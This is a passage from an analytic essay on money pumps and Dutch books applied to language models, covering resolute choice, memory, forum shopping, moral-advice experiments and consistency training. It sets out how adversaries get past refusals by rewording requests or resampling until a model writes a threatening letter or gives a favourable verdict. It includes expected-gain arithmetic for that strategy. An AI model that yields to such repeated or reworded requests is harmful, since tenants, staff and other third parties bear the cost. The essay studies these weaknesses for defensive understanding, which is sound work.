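An adversary who doesn't know whether a model looks ahead may therefore choose the wrong pump. Sampling adds another difficulty, because a model that samples can predict only the odds of its later answers. In Goldstein's example, a model that refuses B has a 0.6 probability of ending with C and a 0.4 probability of keeping A. The model usually prefers A to B and B to C, but those preferences don't settle whether it would take B or the gamble between A and C, so the reasoning that made the professor pay stops at the second offer.

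### Keeping to a plan

The professor's backward reasoning, like the doctor's last switch, relies on the principle that only options still available affect what it is rational to choose. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. When the dean offers C, the professor should compare C with A and ignore how she reached that choice.

A model in a new conversation can hardly avoid satisfying this principle, because its context doesn't contain the earlier offers. It can still use backward induction if it has a description of the offers still to come. But without memory it can't use resolute choice, the remaining way to avoid the Upfront Money Pump. A resolute professor decides at the start to refuse every offer, and still refuses the last one even though she would rather have C.

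Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she might manage this. The simplest is that she acts against her preference. He thinks that would be irrational, since her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. If she still prefers C after taking everything into account, the plan no longer serves her ends.

She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she now prefers A to C. That would save her money. But Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, those preferences still look irrational.

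Another account is that she can't depart from the plan once she has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, who can usually break their own plans. A model's situation may differ, because a developer could write software that rejects every change to the egg order after the first, which would stop the model from going round the loop. This would protect the school, but Gustafsson's second objection still applies. The ability to bind oneself is an extra option that the professor's original problem doesn't include, so the school would face a different problem, and an exploiter could make that option expensive.

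Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans or about not being exploited. She would then rank getting C after breaking her plan below getting A as planned, even though she prefers C to A when nothing else is at stake. Gustafsson replies that by the last offer, her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it. Regret about losing the chance to keep A for free concerns a sunk cost.

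This reply is persuasive for contracts and fees, but less so for some moral choices. If a parent has promised her teenager not to read his messages, breaking the promise would wrong him, and she can still avoid that wrong when the next offer arrives. A model that advises her should take the promise into account. Reading the messages after promising not to is a different option from reading them without having promised, so a cycle among the original options may no longer exist.

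*Money Pump with Foresight* argues that a resolute chooser, one who keeps to a plan, can't be exploited, but that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute because it applies to single actions, not to series of them. On this view, a model can avoid exploitation by keeping to its plan, but abandoning the plan isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Options already turned down

Gustafsson also considers a weaker kind of resoluteness, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the professor, who prefers C when the last offer comes, but it can help an agent whose preferences have gaps.

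Suppose a model has no preference between gently telling the mother with dementia that her husband has died and saying that he is at the grocery store. It isn't indifferent either, because making one option slightly better or worse wouldn't give it a preference. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete. An adversary can get the model to swap the gentle truth for the lie, and then the lie for a slightly harsher version of the truth. The model ends up with an option it ranks below the one it started with, although its preferences contain no cycle. But it could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences.

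An agent can prevent the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a model that has given up the gentle truth must refuse the harsh truth and stay with the lie. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which offers are coming and uses backward induction, it can follow the rule without ever acting against a preference.

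Gustafsson objects to the weaker kind of resoluteness because an agent with no preference for following its plan does nothing obviously irrational by departing from it. Although this is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires the rule, a developer can still use it to prevent the loss.

The rule has a bigger drawback for the professor. After swapping A for C, she would have to refuse B because it is worse than A, which she has already turned down. But she prefers B to C, so the rule protects her only by making her act against that preference.

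An agent can follow the rule only if it has a record of the options it has turned down. In a new conversation, the model is given the lie as its current plan and the harsh truth as an alternative, with no record that the gentle truth was ever available. If it chooses between unranked options as if by coin toss, an adversary who repeats refused offers needs an average of two attempts per swap, or four for the whole loop. Recording only the current plan would not prevent this, but adding a short list of rejected options would.

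### People who lost money to their own preferences

Economists have tried arbitrage, which means deliberately exploiting such inconsistencies, on people who choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early study of this, followed by *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990).

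Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, write that Chu and Chu compelled participants whose choices and prices conflicted to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. Participants who repeated the same tasks quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of gambles.

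The experiment tested whether people would change their stated choices and prices after a loss, and they did. Because the trades were compulsory, it didn't test whether people would accept them.

Loomes and colleagues also describe two follow-up studies. In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The lesson worked mainly by lowering the price people put on the riskier gamble. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they taught people about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking any of their money.

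People seem to learn less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited individual participants' inconsistencies. The gap between what people would pay for a gamble and what they would accept to give it up shrank with repetition, but the conflict between their choices and their prices did not. Loomes and colleagues suggest that a clear loss within minutes of a choice sobers people in a way that everyday markets rarely do. They think that outside experiments, people usually meet transparent money pumps only in confidence tricks. A simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protects people from these tricks more than consistent preferences do.

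A model can't carry a lesson from one conversation to the next unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. If the dealer takes the school's order around the loop one week, the same model answers the next week and is just as likely to accept. Within a single conversation, the fees are in the context, and a model might learn from them as Chu and Chu's participants did.

Cherry and Shogren's result suggests an easier approach. A developer could put a worked example of a money pump in the model's standing instructions, so that every conversation starts with it. An experiment could test whether models respond as people did by comparing how often a model's choices conflict with its prices when the example is included and when it is not. The test would use gambles that the example doesn't mention.

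### Saved notes and parallel copies

ChatGPT and Claude both offer memory features, which add saved notes or parts of earlier conversations to the context of a new one.

Such notes protect against a money pump only if they contain the earlier offers and the model sees them when the next offer is made. If the program files its notes by customer, a dealer can return under another name and the model will have no record of the first swap. Attaching the notes to the egg order would be safer, because the model would then see the order's history whoever makes the next offer. Notes can also remind a model of its decisions. Claudius was offering discounts again within days of announcing a plan to eliminate them, and a note shown before every sale might have helped it keep to the plan.

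Many copies of a model can run in parallel conversations, and an adversary who finds a preference cycle in one copy can expect to find it in every other. The copies don't share a context, but they have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they give the same probabilities to the same answers when they get the same prompt. Someone making offers to three strangers would have no reason to expect them all to have the same cycle.

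If the copies all act for one owner, the adversary doesn't have to wait for a refusal before trying again. If each copy has a 0.6 chance of accepting, independently of the others, making the same offer in five conversations at once gets at least one acceptance about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). The swaps still have to happen in order, because the model can't exchange C for B until it holds C.

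If the copies act for different owners, an acceptance from one school's model doesn't change another school's egg order, so the dealer has to take each order through the cycle separately. But the dealer needs to discover the cycle only once, and can then make the same three offers to every school that uses the model.

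## What an adversary gains from an inconsistent verdict

The dealer needs the school's model to agree to three swaps before the egg order is back where it started, but most people who might exploit a model's moral verdicts need only one answer. Suppose a landlord wants a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. The model refuses to write it when he describes its purpose one way but agrees when he describes it another way, so the refusal has only delayed him by a few minutes.

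In the dean's scheme, the $60 he gains is the same $60 the professor loses. The landlord's gain comes from the tenant, not the model. He gets an empty flat and the tenant loses a home, and the two may be worth very different amounts. If the model's answer, whenever someone asks, is that landlords shouldn't bully tenants, writing the letter is a loss by the model's own standards, but the landlord would gain just as much if a model with no standards wrote it.

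### What an adversary can get

The landlord gets a letter that the model would refuse to write under another description. A second copy is worth nothing to him, so he can't profit from the same letter twice. But if he has twenty tenants, he can ask for twenty letters, each harming a different tenant, and the description that worked once may work again.

An adversary can also gain an endorsement to quote. An employer who wants to read the staff's private messages could keep asking until a model calls this acceptable, and then put the answer in a memo. The employer gains only if the memo persuades people, in which case it gets to read the messages and the staff lose their privacy. Quoting the same model a second time adds little. The staff may also be able to get an endorsement of their own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models given opposing framings of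 a quarrel affirmed conflicting moral views in nearly half of the cases.

An adversary gains more from a favourable verdict when a decision depends on it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard questions from real court cases, each with the facts, both parties' arguments and the question of who should win. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes named different winners when asked the identical question again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from sampling. If a dispute service relied on such a model, a losing party who managed to ask again could win, and the opponent would lose, not the model. The winner could collect only once per dispute, but a firm with a thousand similar disputes could try the same thing in each.

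In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of scientific peer review with AI reviewers, rejected papers did score higher when they were revised and resubmitted. Average scores rose by 0.30 points for papers written by AI and 0.36 for papers written by people. After two rounds of revision, the reviewers had accepted every AI-written paper but still rejected some of the human-written ones. The revisions followed the reviewers' comments, so some of the papers may simply have improved. At a real conference with limited places, an undeserved acceptance would harm whoever missed out on a place because of it.

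Inconsistent decisions don't always favour an adversary. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) describes a test in which three models each took the same 15 dossiers through a series of approval steps, three times over. The models completed 35, 19 and 11 of their 45 runs successfully, and the number of dossiers that succeeded on all three attempts was nine, three and zero. No run produced a false approval, so a second attempt would have helped some people with sound dossiers but nobody with a bad one. However, an adversary may need only one false approval, and a test with 15 dossiers can't rule out rare ones.

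Exploitation most resembles a money pump when the model controls money or goods, as Claudius did in Anthropic's shop. A customer who persuades the model to give away a bag of chips gains roughly what the owner loses, and can repeat this until the stock runs out.

### The value of one favourable answer

Suppose a hardship fund pays $100 to anyone a model judges deserving. An applicant with a weak case gets a favourable verdict 10 percent of the time, and each application takes $1 worth of effort. An attempt brings in $10 on average, so it is worth making. In general, an attempt is worth making whenever pV is greater than c, where p is the probability of a favourable verdict, V is its value and c is the cost of each attempt.

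After a refusal, the applicant faces the same choice as before, so she should keep going until she succeeds. Let G be her expected net gain from this plan. She pays c, and then she either receives V or starts again:

G = −c + pV + (1 − p)G, which gives G = V − c/p.

The second term is the cost of an attempt multiplied by 1/p, the average number of attempts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses the same average for software that keeps calling a model until a checker accepts the output. With the fund's numbers, the applicant expects to make $100 − $1/0.1 = $90.

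If the fund limits her to M attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^M, and her expected gain is that chance multiplied by V − c/p.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a favourable verdict | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $9 |
| 5 | 41% | $37 |
| 10 | 65% | $59 |
| 20 | 88% | $79 |
| No limit | 100% | $90 |

The applicant can profit without a cycle. The model doesn't have to rank anything, and she throws away every verdict except the one she wanted. The model doesn't have to contradict itself either. If it approved every application, p would be 1 and she would make $99.

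But she can never make more than $100 from one application, because the fund pays only once. A money pump has no such limit. Suppose each offer to the school also costs the dealer a dollar. If the school has a 0.6 chance of accepting each offer, a lap takes five offers on average and brings in $15 in fees, so he nets $10 a lap. After nine laps he has made as much as the applicant, and after fifty he has made $500.

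The forum post *Money pumping* similarly distinguishes two kinds of pump. A strong pump returns both sides to exactly where they started, so it can run until the victim has no cash left or changes their preferences. A weak pump pays the exploiter once per set-up, and the exploiter must then wait for a new one. A favourable verdict is like a weak pump in that the applicant can gain again only if she has something new to apply for.

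Contributors to another forum discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, had trouble finding a clear case of the strong pump, even though unlimited income ought to make it more attractive. They suggested that the profit on each trade may be too small, that it takes work to find a loop in someone's preferences, and that victims change their behaviour once they notice. These obstacles matter much less to someone who wants a single answer from a model. One verdict can be worth a lot, they don't need to find a loop, and a model in a new conversation has no record of the earlier refusals.

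### When the calculation fails

The applicant's $90, like the dealer's five offers per lap, depends on independent attempts with the same chance of success. But some models hardly vary their answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model on each of 200 forum posts. They scored the spread of the verdicts from 0, when all 15 agree, to 1, when the model gives every possible verdict equally often. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so someone who disliked the first verdict and asked again would usually have got the same one.

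An average chance of 10 percent can therefore mislead. Suppose the model approves 20 percent of the time in half of all weak cases, and never in the other half. An applicant who doesn't know which kind of case she has should give up after 14 refusals, and her expected gain is about $38 instead of $90.

She could also change what she writes after each refusal, as authors did in the peer-review simulation. Her chances may improve with every attempt if the model explains its refusals, but they could also get worse. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, adding a line of self-defence to a post often backfired, as it did for the man who questioned his girlfriend's tea.

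The calculation also assumes that the adversary recognises success. Success is easy to recognise when he wants a grant or a quotable verdict, but someone who asks for technical help because he lacks the knowledge may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, if s is the chance that an attempt passes the check and b is the chance that it passes and is wrong, the chance of ending up with a wrong answer is b/s. Suppose 10 percent of answers look right to the adversary, and 4 percent of all answers look right but are useless. He will keep a useless answer 40 percent of the time. If a good answer is worth $100 and each attempt costs $1, his expected gain falls from $90 to $50.

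Finally, a refusal must leave the applicant no worse off, apart from the effort of asking. If the fund accepts one application per person and checks names, the applicant's expected gain is $9, as in the first row of the table.

### Choosing a court, an expert or an answer

Lawyers have long worried about forum shopping, in which a litigant brings a case in whichever court is most likely to favour their side. The federal court in Marshall, Texas, became popular with patent holders, who won 78 percent of their cases there, compared with a national average of 59 percent. By 2022, one judge in Waco, also in Texas, was receiving almost a quarter of all American patent infringement cases.

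Someone who picks among a model's answers is like a litigant who shops for a favorable court. Both try to win by choosing who decides or how to put the question, whatever the merits of the case. But a litigant normally chooses the court before knowing the ruling and is then bound by it, while the landlord sees the model's answer first and can ignore it. The litigant's opponent can also ask the court to send the case elsewhere, but nobody speaks for the tenant when the landlord opens a new conversation.

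The comparison also fails for remedies. After patent plaintiffs rushed to file in Waco, the federal courts in western Texas began assigning new patent cases filed there at random among 12 judges. This works because each litigant gets only one assignment. A model that samples already gives its verdicts at random, and an adversary benefits by asking again.

A better comparison is a party to a lawsuit who hires one expert after another and calls only the one with a helpful report, which Gelbach (2014) analyzes in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*. Suppose a test wrongly finds contamination in clean soil 5 percent of the time. If 15 experts each run the test once, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54 percent, and with 100 experts it is over 99 percent. Gelbach shows that if enough money is at stake, each side will keep hiring experts until it finds a helpful one. The court then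 learns nothing from either expert, because each side would have found one whether or not the soil was contaminated.

A quoted moral verdict can lose its value as evidence in the same way. Suppose a model calls an act acceptable 90 percent of the time if it is acceptable and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that a reader of the employer's memo starts out 50 percent confident that the act is acceptable. If the employer asked once, the favourable verdict should raise the reader's confidence to 90 percent. If the employer was prepared to ask up to ten times, it should raise it to only about 61 percent, because even an unacceptable act would get at least one favourable verdict 65 percent of the time. If the employer would have kept asking until it got a favourable verdict, the quotation is no evidence that the act is acceptable.

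Judge Richard Posner proposed making lawyers disclose every expert they had approached. For someone shopping among a model's answers, a similar rule would leave p unchanged but reduce V, since few readers would be impressed by a verdict that came after nine refusals. Gelbach thinks disclosure would reduce expert mining without always ending it. In his example, a test for contamination has a 5 percent false alarm rate and misses contamination 20 percent of the time. If one result is positive and one negative, the negative is more likely to be the mistake, and someone who started at 50 percent should now put the chance of contamination at 77 percent. So a plaintiff whose first expert found nothing might hire a second, even though the court will hear about both.

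Excluding every expert after the first would remove the incentive, but it would also punish a party whose first expert wrote a bad report. Honest chatbot users have similar reasons to ask twice, such as an unclear first question.

In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom (2024) describes asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, a disputed word in an insurance policy. The court decided the case on other grounds. Newsom accepts that lawyers and judges might shop around among models or manipulate their questions, but replies that they can already do this with dictionaries. He recommends asking more than one model and reporting the questions and the range of answers.

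Asking several models helps only if the lawyer reports all of the answers. Otherwise, a lawyer looking for a favorable answer has more to choose from, and a court can't easily find out about the conversations the lawyer leaves out. Gelbach admits that a rule about experts would face the same difficulty, and relies on professional norms and severe penalties to keep lawyers honest. Those norms and penalties don't apply to a landlord or an employer who quotes a chatbot.

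### Users who take the first answer

Inconsistent advice can harm honest users without an adversary, as it did in the health department's case. Two parents with the same worry may ask whether to read their teenagers' messages and get opposite verdicts. If both follow the advice, at least one acts on a mistaken verdict.

How often a model gives a stray verdict matters much more to these parents than to an adversary. If it happens 2 percent of the time, only one honest user in fifty gets that verdict, but an adversary who values it at $100 and pays $1 per attempt still expects to gain $100 − $1/0.02 = $50. At 50 percent, 25 times as many honest users get the verdict, while the adversary's expected gain rises only to $98. A low rate of conflict in tests is therefore good news for people who ask once, but much less reassuring about people who keep asking.

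The best-known experiment on inconsistent moral advice is reported in Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings, each in a new conversation, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, throwing a switch sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the second, pushing a large stranger off a bridge stops the trolley and kills him.

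The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had nearly the same effect whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor. When participants were asked what they would have thought without the advice, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment. But their answers to that question also depended on which advice they had read, so they had underestimated its influence. The analysis covers only the 767 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

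The same researchers repeated the bridge version in May 2023. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report that 70 percent of participants approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT advised it, against 27 percent after it advised the opposite. The figures in the first experiment had been 63 and 25 percent. When the researchers removed ChatGPT's arguments from the advice, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, not a statistically significant change from the version with arguments. So the arguments were not what persuaded people. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a painful choice.

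Unlike Krügel and colleagues, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that advice given to people in Japan changed their judgments about the switch but not about the bridge. Ikeda says this was apparent only because the study included people who got no advice, 22.5 percent of whom approved of pushing the stranger. The no-advice group can't explain the different results, because Krügel and colleagues compared people who had read opposite advice, and the same comparison showed no detectable difference in Ikeda's bridge version. Differences in the participants or the advice may explain them. Ikeda had GPT-4 write a case for each side on request, while Krügel and colleagues used answers that ChatGPT had given when asked for its view.

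These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about ChatGPT, which had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time of the second paper. They are also better evidence about quoted endorsements than about ordinary use, because the participants hadn't asked ChatGPT anything. They read an answer that somebody else had chosen, as the readers of the employer's memo do.

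In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. They rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings moved from 7.49 to 7.10 when it argued for leniency and from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, they were 6.97 and 4.67. Ratings did not change after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

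High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would produce the same pattern. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings averaged 5.4 and had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out this explanation. The study concerns deliberate persuasion, which benefits whoever writes the chatbot's instructions. It doesn't show that a verdict a model gives by chance would influence someone for as long.

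Some users mislead only themselves. A parent who wants to read her teenager's messages may ask again after the model says no, and stop when it says yes. She isn't trying to cheat anyone, and she gains mostly relief. But she has picked her answer just as the landlord did, and her teenager loses privacy as a result.

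## Whether consistency would protect a model, and what else inconsistency shows

The landlord gets his letter because the model's answer changes with the wording. Making the model answer consistently is an obvious remedy, and a theorem supports it for probabilities.

An agent whose betting prices break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This is a reason to obey the laws only if obeying them prevents such a loss. The converse result shows that it does, since no set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey the laws. Andrews credits Bruno de Finetti with both results, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

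The proof of the converse is short. A bet at the agent's own price has an average gain of zero according to the agent's probabilities. If those probabilities obey the laws, several such bets together also have an average gain of zero. That is, Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ = 0, where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j and gⱼ is what the agent gains in it. Since the probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, the gains can't all be below zero.

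Consistency gives only narrow protection. The theorem requires limits on the bets, such as a finite number of them, and it rules out only losses that the prices alone guarantee. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to rain in the desert and 0.1 to no rain is coherent, but anyone who knows the desert can make money betting against it on most days.

A similar converse holds for trades. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of its options and accepts a swap only if it gets something it ranks higher. Every swap moves it up the ranking, so no series of swaps can take it from A to the soured version A−. Gustafsson adds that agents who use foresight avoid exploitation even in an endless series of offers if they follow expected utility theory, which tells them to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value.

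So if the model reliably acted on its ranking, consistency would protect the school's egg order from the dealer. The landlord is a different kind of adversary because he offers no trade.

### Three models and one harmful request

Suppose three models each get the landlord's request for a threatening letter in ten wordings. All ten state the same facts, and each model always gives the same reply to the same wording. The first model never writes the letter, the second writes it for three of the wordings, and the third writes it for all ten.

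| Model | Letters written | Pairs of wordings with conflicting answers | Landlord's chance with one random wording | Landlord's chance if he tries all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 21 of 45 | 30% | 100% |
| Complying | 10 of 10 | 0 of 45 | 100% | 100% |

The refusing model and the complying model both pass a consistency test, and only the mixed model fails. But the landlord would choose the complying model, because it gives him his letter at the first attempt. It does the same for every other landlord, including those who would have given up after one refusal.

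The landlord's benefit from choosing his words is his chance of success with the best wording minus his average chance across wordings. This is 70 percentage points with the mixed model and zero with the other two. Consistency removes the gain from rewording, but he may still gain a great deal just by asking. If exploiting a model includes getting harmful help from it, there is no converse theorem for moral verdicts, because a consistent model can still be exploited.

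Inconsistency can even be less bad than consistency. The mixed model refused seven times, which is better than the complying model, which never refused. Incoherent probabilities don't always cost money either. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book guarantees that the incoherent agent wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this arrangement, which Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book".

Training a model to answer consistently could therefore help or harm. If a developer trained each model to always give its most common answer, the mixed model would stop writing the letter, but a model that had written it for six of the ten wordings would write it for all ten.

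Incoherent probabilities are easier to repair than inconsistent verdicts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* extends the known result that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared error whatever turns out to be true. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, the squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it stays dry, it falls from 0.74 to 0.72. Yes-or-no verdicts have no halfway point, so a model that makes two conflicting verdicts agree ends up with either two right answers or two wrong ones.

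### Whether capable systems will become coherent anyway

Some researchers expect AI systems to become consistent as they become more capable. Stephen Omohundro first suggested an argument for this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values. Accepting sure losses is incompetent. Developers work to make their systems competent, and incompetent systems fail in the market. So advanced systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.

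One reply is that cyclic preferences cause a loss only if someone exploits them. To pump the school's model, a dealer has to know how it ranks the farms, be able to supply eggs from all three, and want to cheat the school. If no such dealer exists, removing the cycle doesn't save the school any money. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, so their preferences can be cyclic. They also face fierce competition, yet companies have not abandoned voting. Either few people are in a position to exploit a board's cycles, or voting has benefits that outweigh the risk.

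I find the comparison with boards less reassuring for language models. An outsider can't try a thousand offers on a board in private, but he can try them on a public model before he approaches a school that uses it. This makes a cycle much easier to find, though he still needs the eggs to exploit it.

A coherent agent could also still be exploited in most of the ways people actually exploit each other. Fraudsters rely on knowing more than their victims, and other people use threats or economic power. A worker with consistent preferences may accept a terrible wage if the alternative is hunger. And if the landlord falsely claims that his tenant has attacked a neighbour, a model with consistent principles may apply them to the false story and write a harsh letter.

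Making a model coherent takes effort that a developer could instead spend on teaching it to recognise lies. Checking for coherence is also hard when many claims are logically related. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Thirty independent yes-or-no claims have more than a billion possible combinations of true and false.

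Making a model more consistent can also make its moral advice worse. Suppose a developer wants to remove the cycle among reading the teenager's messages, questioning the friends and taking the phone away. Reversing any one of the three comparisons is enough, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one to reverse. If the developer reverses one the model had right, the model gives worse advice on that comparison.

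Even if these replies are right, competition could still have some effect. Developers have good reason to fix a weakness that customers are using to get free goods, but much less reason to look for a cycle in a model's verdicts about three victims, since nobody can trade the victims.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The argument's first premise, about sure losses, is also in doubt. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove it, but critics object that none of the cited theorems does.

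In the best known of these theorems, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must be complete, meaning without gaps, and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same. Finally, they must be continuous, which means roughly that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small, to get something better.

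The theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorem does, but it applies to an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Connecting the four axioms to losses requires a separate money pump for each axiom, and a money pump depends on assumptions that a critic can deny.

The critics have a good case on the axioms of completeness and continuity. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. An agent that violates continuity might, for example, pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. It gets a little safety for its penny, so it hasn't given up something for nothing, though the trade may look foolish.

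A defender can make the weaker claim that pressure to avoid losses makes systems more like expected utility maximisers than they would otherwise be. That seems right, but we can't predict much about their behaviour from it. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It looks like the victim of a money pump, but it has maximised its utility at every step if it most wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, and each swap is worth a penny to it. Unless we limit what an agent may care about, we can describe any behaviour as maximising utility, including the complying model's if we say that it values writing letters.

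### Training for consistency without an answer key

Andrews proposes using consistency to evaluate and train models. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and penalise inconsistencies among them. This is attractive because nobody has to decide which answers are right. Andrews provides a method and proofs but ran no experiments.

The method relies on theorems that, like de Finetti's, hold in both directions. One is Afriat's theorem: a set of purchases obeys the generalised axiom of revealed preference if and only if those purchases maximise some utility function. If a model's choices obey the axiom, no further test of those choices can show that the model was irrational in this sense.

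For training, it helps to know how badly a model fails. One way to measure this is to shrink the budgets until the inconsistency disappears. The shopper paid $10 for each of two baskets on a day when the other cost $9. If we count a basket as turned down only when it cost less than 90 percent of what she spent, her purchases no longer conflict. Her score is therefore 0.9, and a model that shopped as she did would get a penalty of 0.1.

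Andrews would present the same problem in several wordings and count any inconsistency. That would expose the conflict between the mixed model's refusals and its letters, but the refusing model and the complying model would both receive a penalty of zero.

As Andrews makes clear, a model that satisfies every axiom has some set of beliefs and some goal that explain its choices, but both could be terrible. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility and sometimes have unappealing goals. The coherence of those models is still disputed, because later tests by Ajayi and colleagues found a lot of remaining incoherence.

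*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports another way such training can go wrong. In its experiments, small models trained against an adversary that looked for Dutch books. The guaranteed profit from betting on claims and their denials fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. A model could avoid Dutch books of this kind by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial would then always add up to 1.

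The remedy was to reward calibration as well, which means that claims given a probability of 0.7 should turn out true about 70 percent of the time. The models then became more coherent without losing accuracy on tasks. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had a measured incoherence close to zero, but it was also almost certain of its answer to most questions, so some of its coherence came from overconfidence.

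Calibration requires claims that someone can check. Nobody keeps a record of which acts turned out to be wrong, so a developer who trains moral verdicts for consistency has to choose some verdicts to hold fixed. The training can then extend those verdicts, including any mistaken ones, to similar cases.

### The flaw without the trades

The discussion so far has been about whether consistency keeps a model from losing or being exploited. On the other reading of the money pump, the loss only reveals a flaw that was already there. If that is right, we should be able to describe the flaw without referring to any trades.

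Gustafsson tried to do this in 2013, nine years before his book. In his version, the dean offers all three contracts at once and the professor has to pick one. Whichever she picks, she prefers another. There are no fees and no later offers, so foresight and resolute choice can't help her. This returns the argument to the main objection Davidson and colleagues raised against Mr. S. before they brought in any money.

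Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that the professor's preferences between pairs don't determine what she prefers when she can have any of the three. His example is a traveller for whom staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering. The traveller can happily choose Rome when offered home, Rome and the mountains together, because going there would seem cultured and not cowardly, and the pairwise cycle doesn't make him regret the choice.

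Gustafsson had anticipated part of this, arguing that we needn't know which contract she would pick, since she would prefer another one whatever she picked. Levy answers that this judges her choice by her pairwise preferences, and the dispute is about whether it should be judged that way. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will also deny that it is always a mistake to choose one option while preferring another.

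Levy's reply has some force for moral verdicts too. Suppose a model's three comparisons mean only "if these are your two options, choose this one". The right choice might then depend on what else is available, as it does for the doctor who shouldn't count lost fingers while she can still save a life. If the comparisons instead mean that one act is morally better than another whatever else is available, it is much harder to see how all three could be correct. So before we call circular verdicts a flaw, we need to know what "better" means in them and whether moral betterness can be circular.

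*Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen, 1996) does something similar for probabilities. Suppose someone is more confident that she will eat sausages tonight than that she will eat either sausages or pasta. Something is wrong with these beliefs, even if she never bets. Christensen's argument has three steps. A degree of belief justifies regarding certain odds as fair, other things being equal. If someone can work out in advance a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a loss, something is wrong with the odds. And if one person's beliefs justify all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs.

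The first step is about justification, so the person doesn't have to be willing to bet. Christensen points out that even agents with no preferences would have defective beliefs if they thought "sausages" more likely than "sausages or pasta". A language model's probabilities can therefore be flawed even if the model has nothing to lose.

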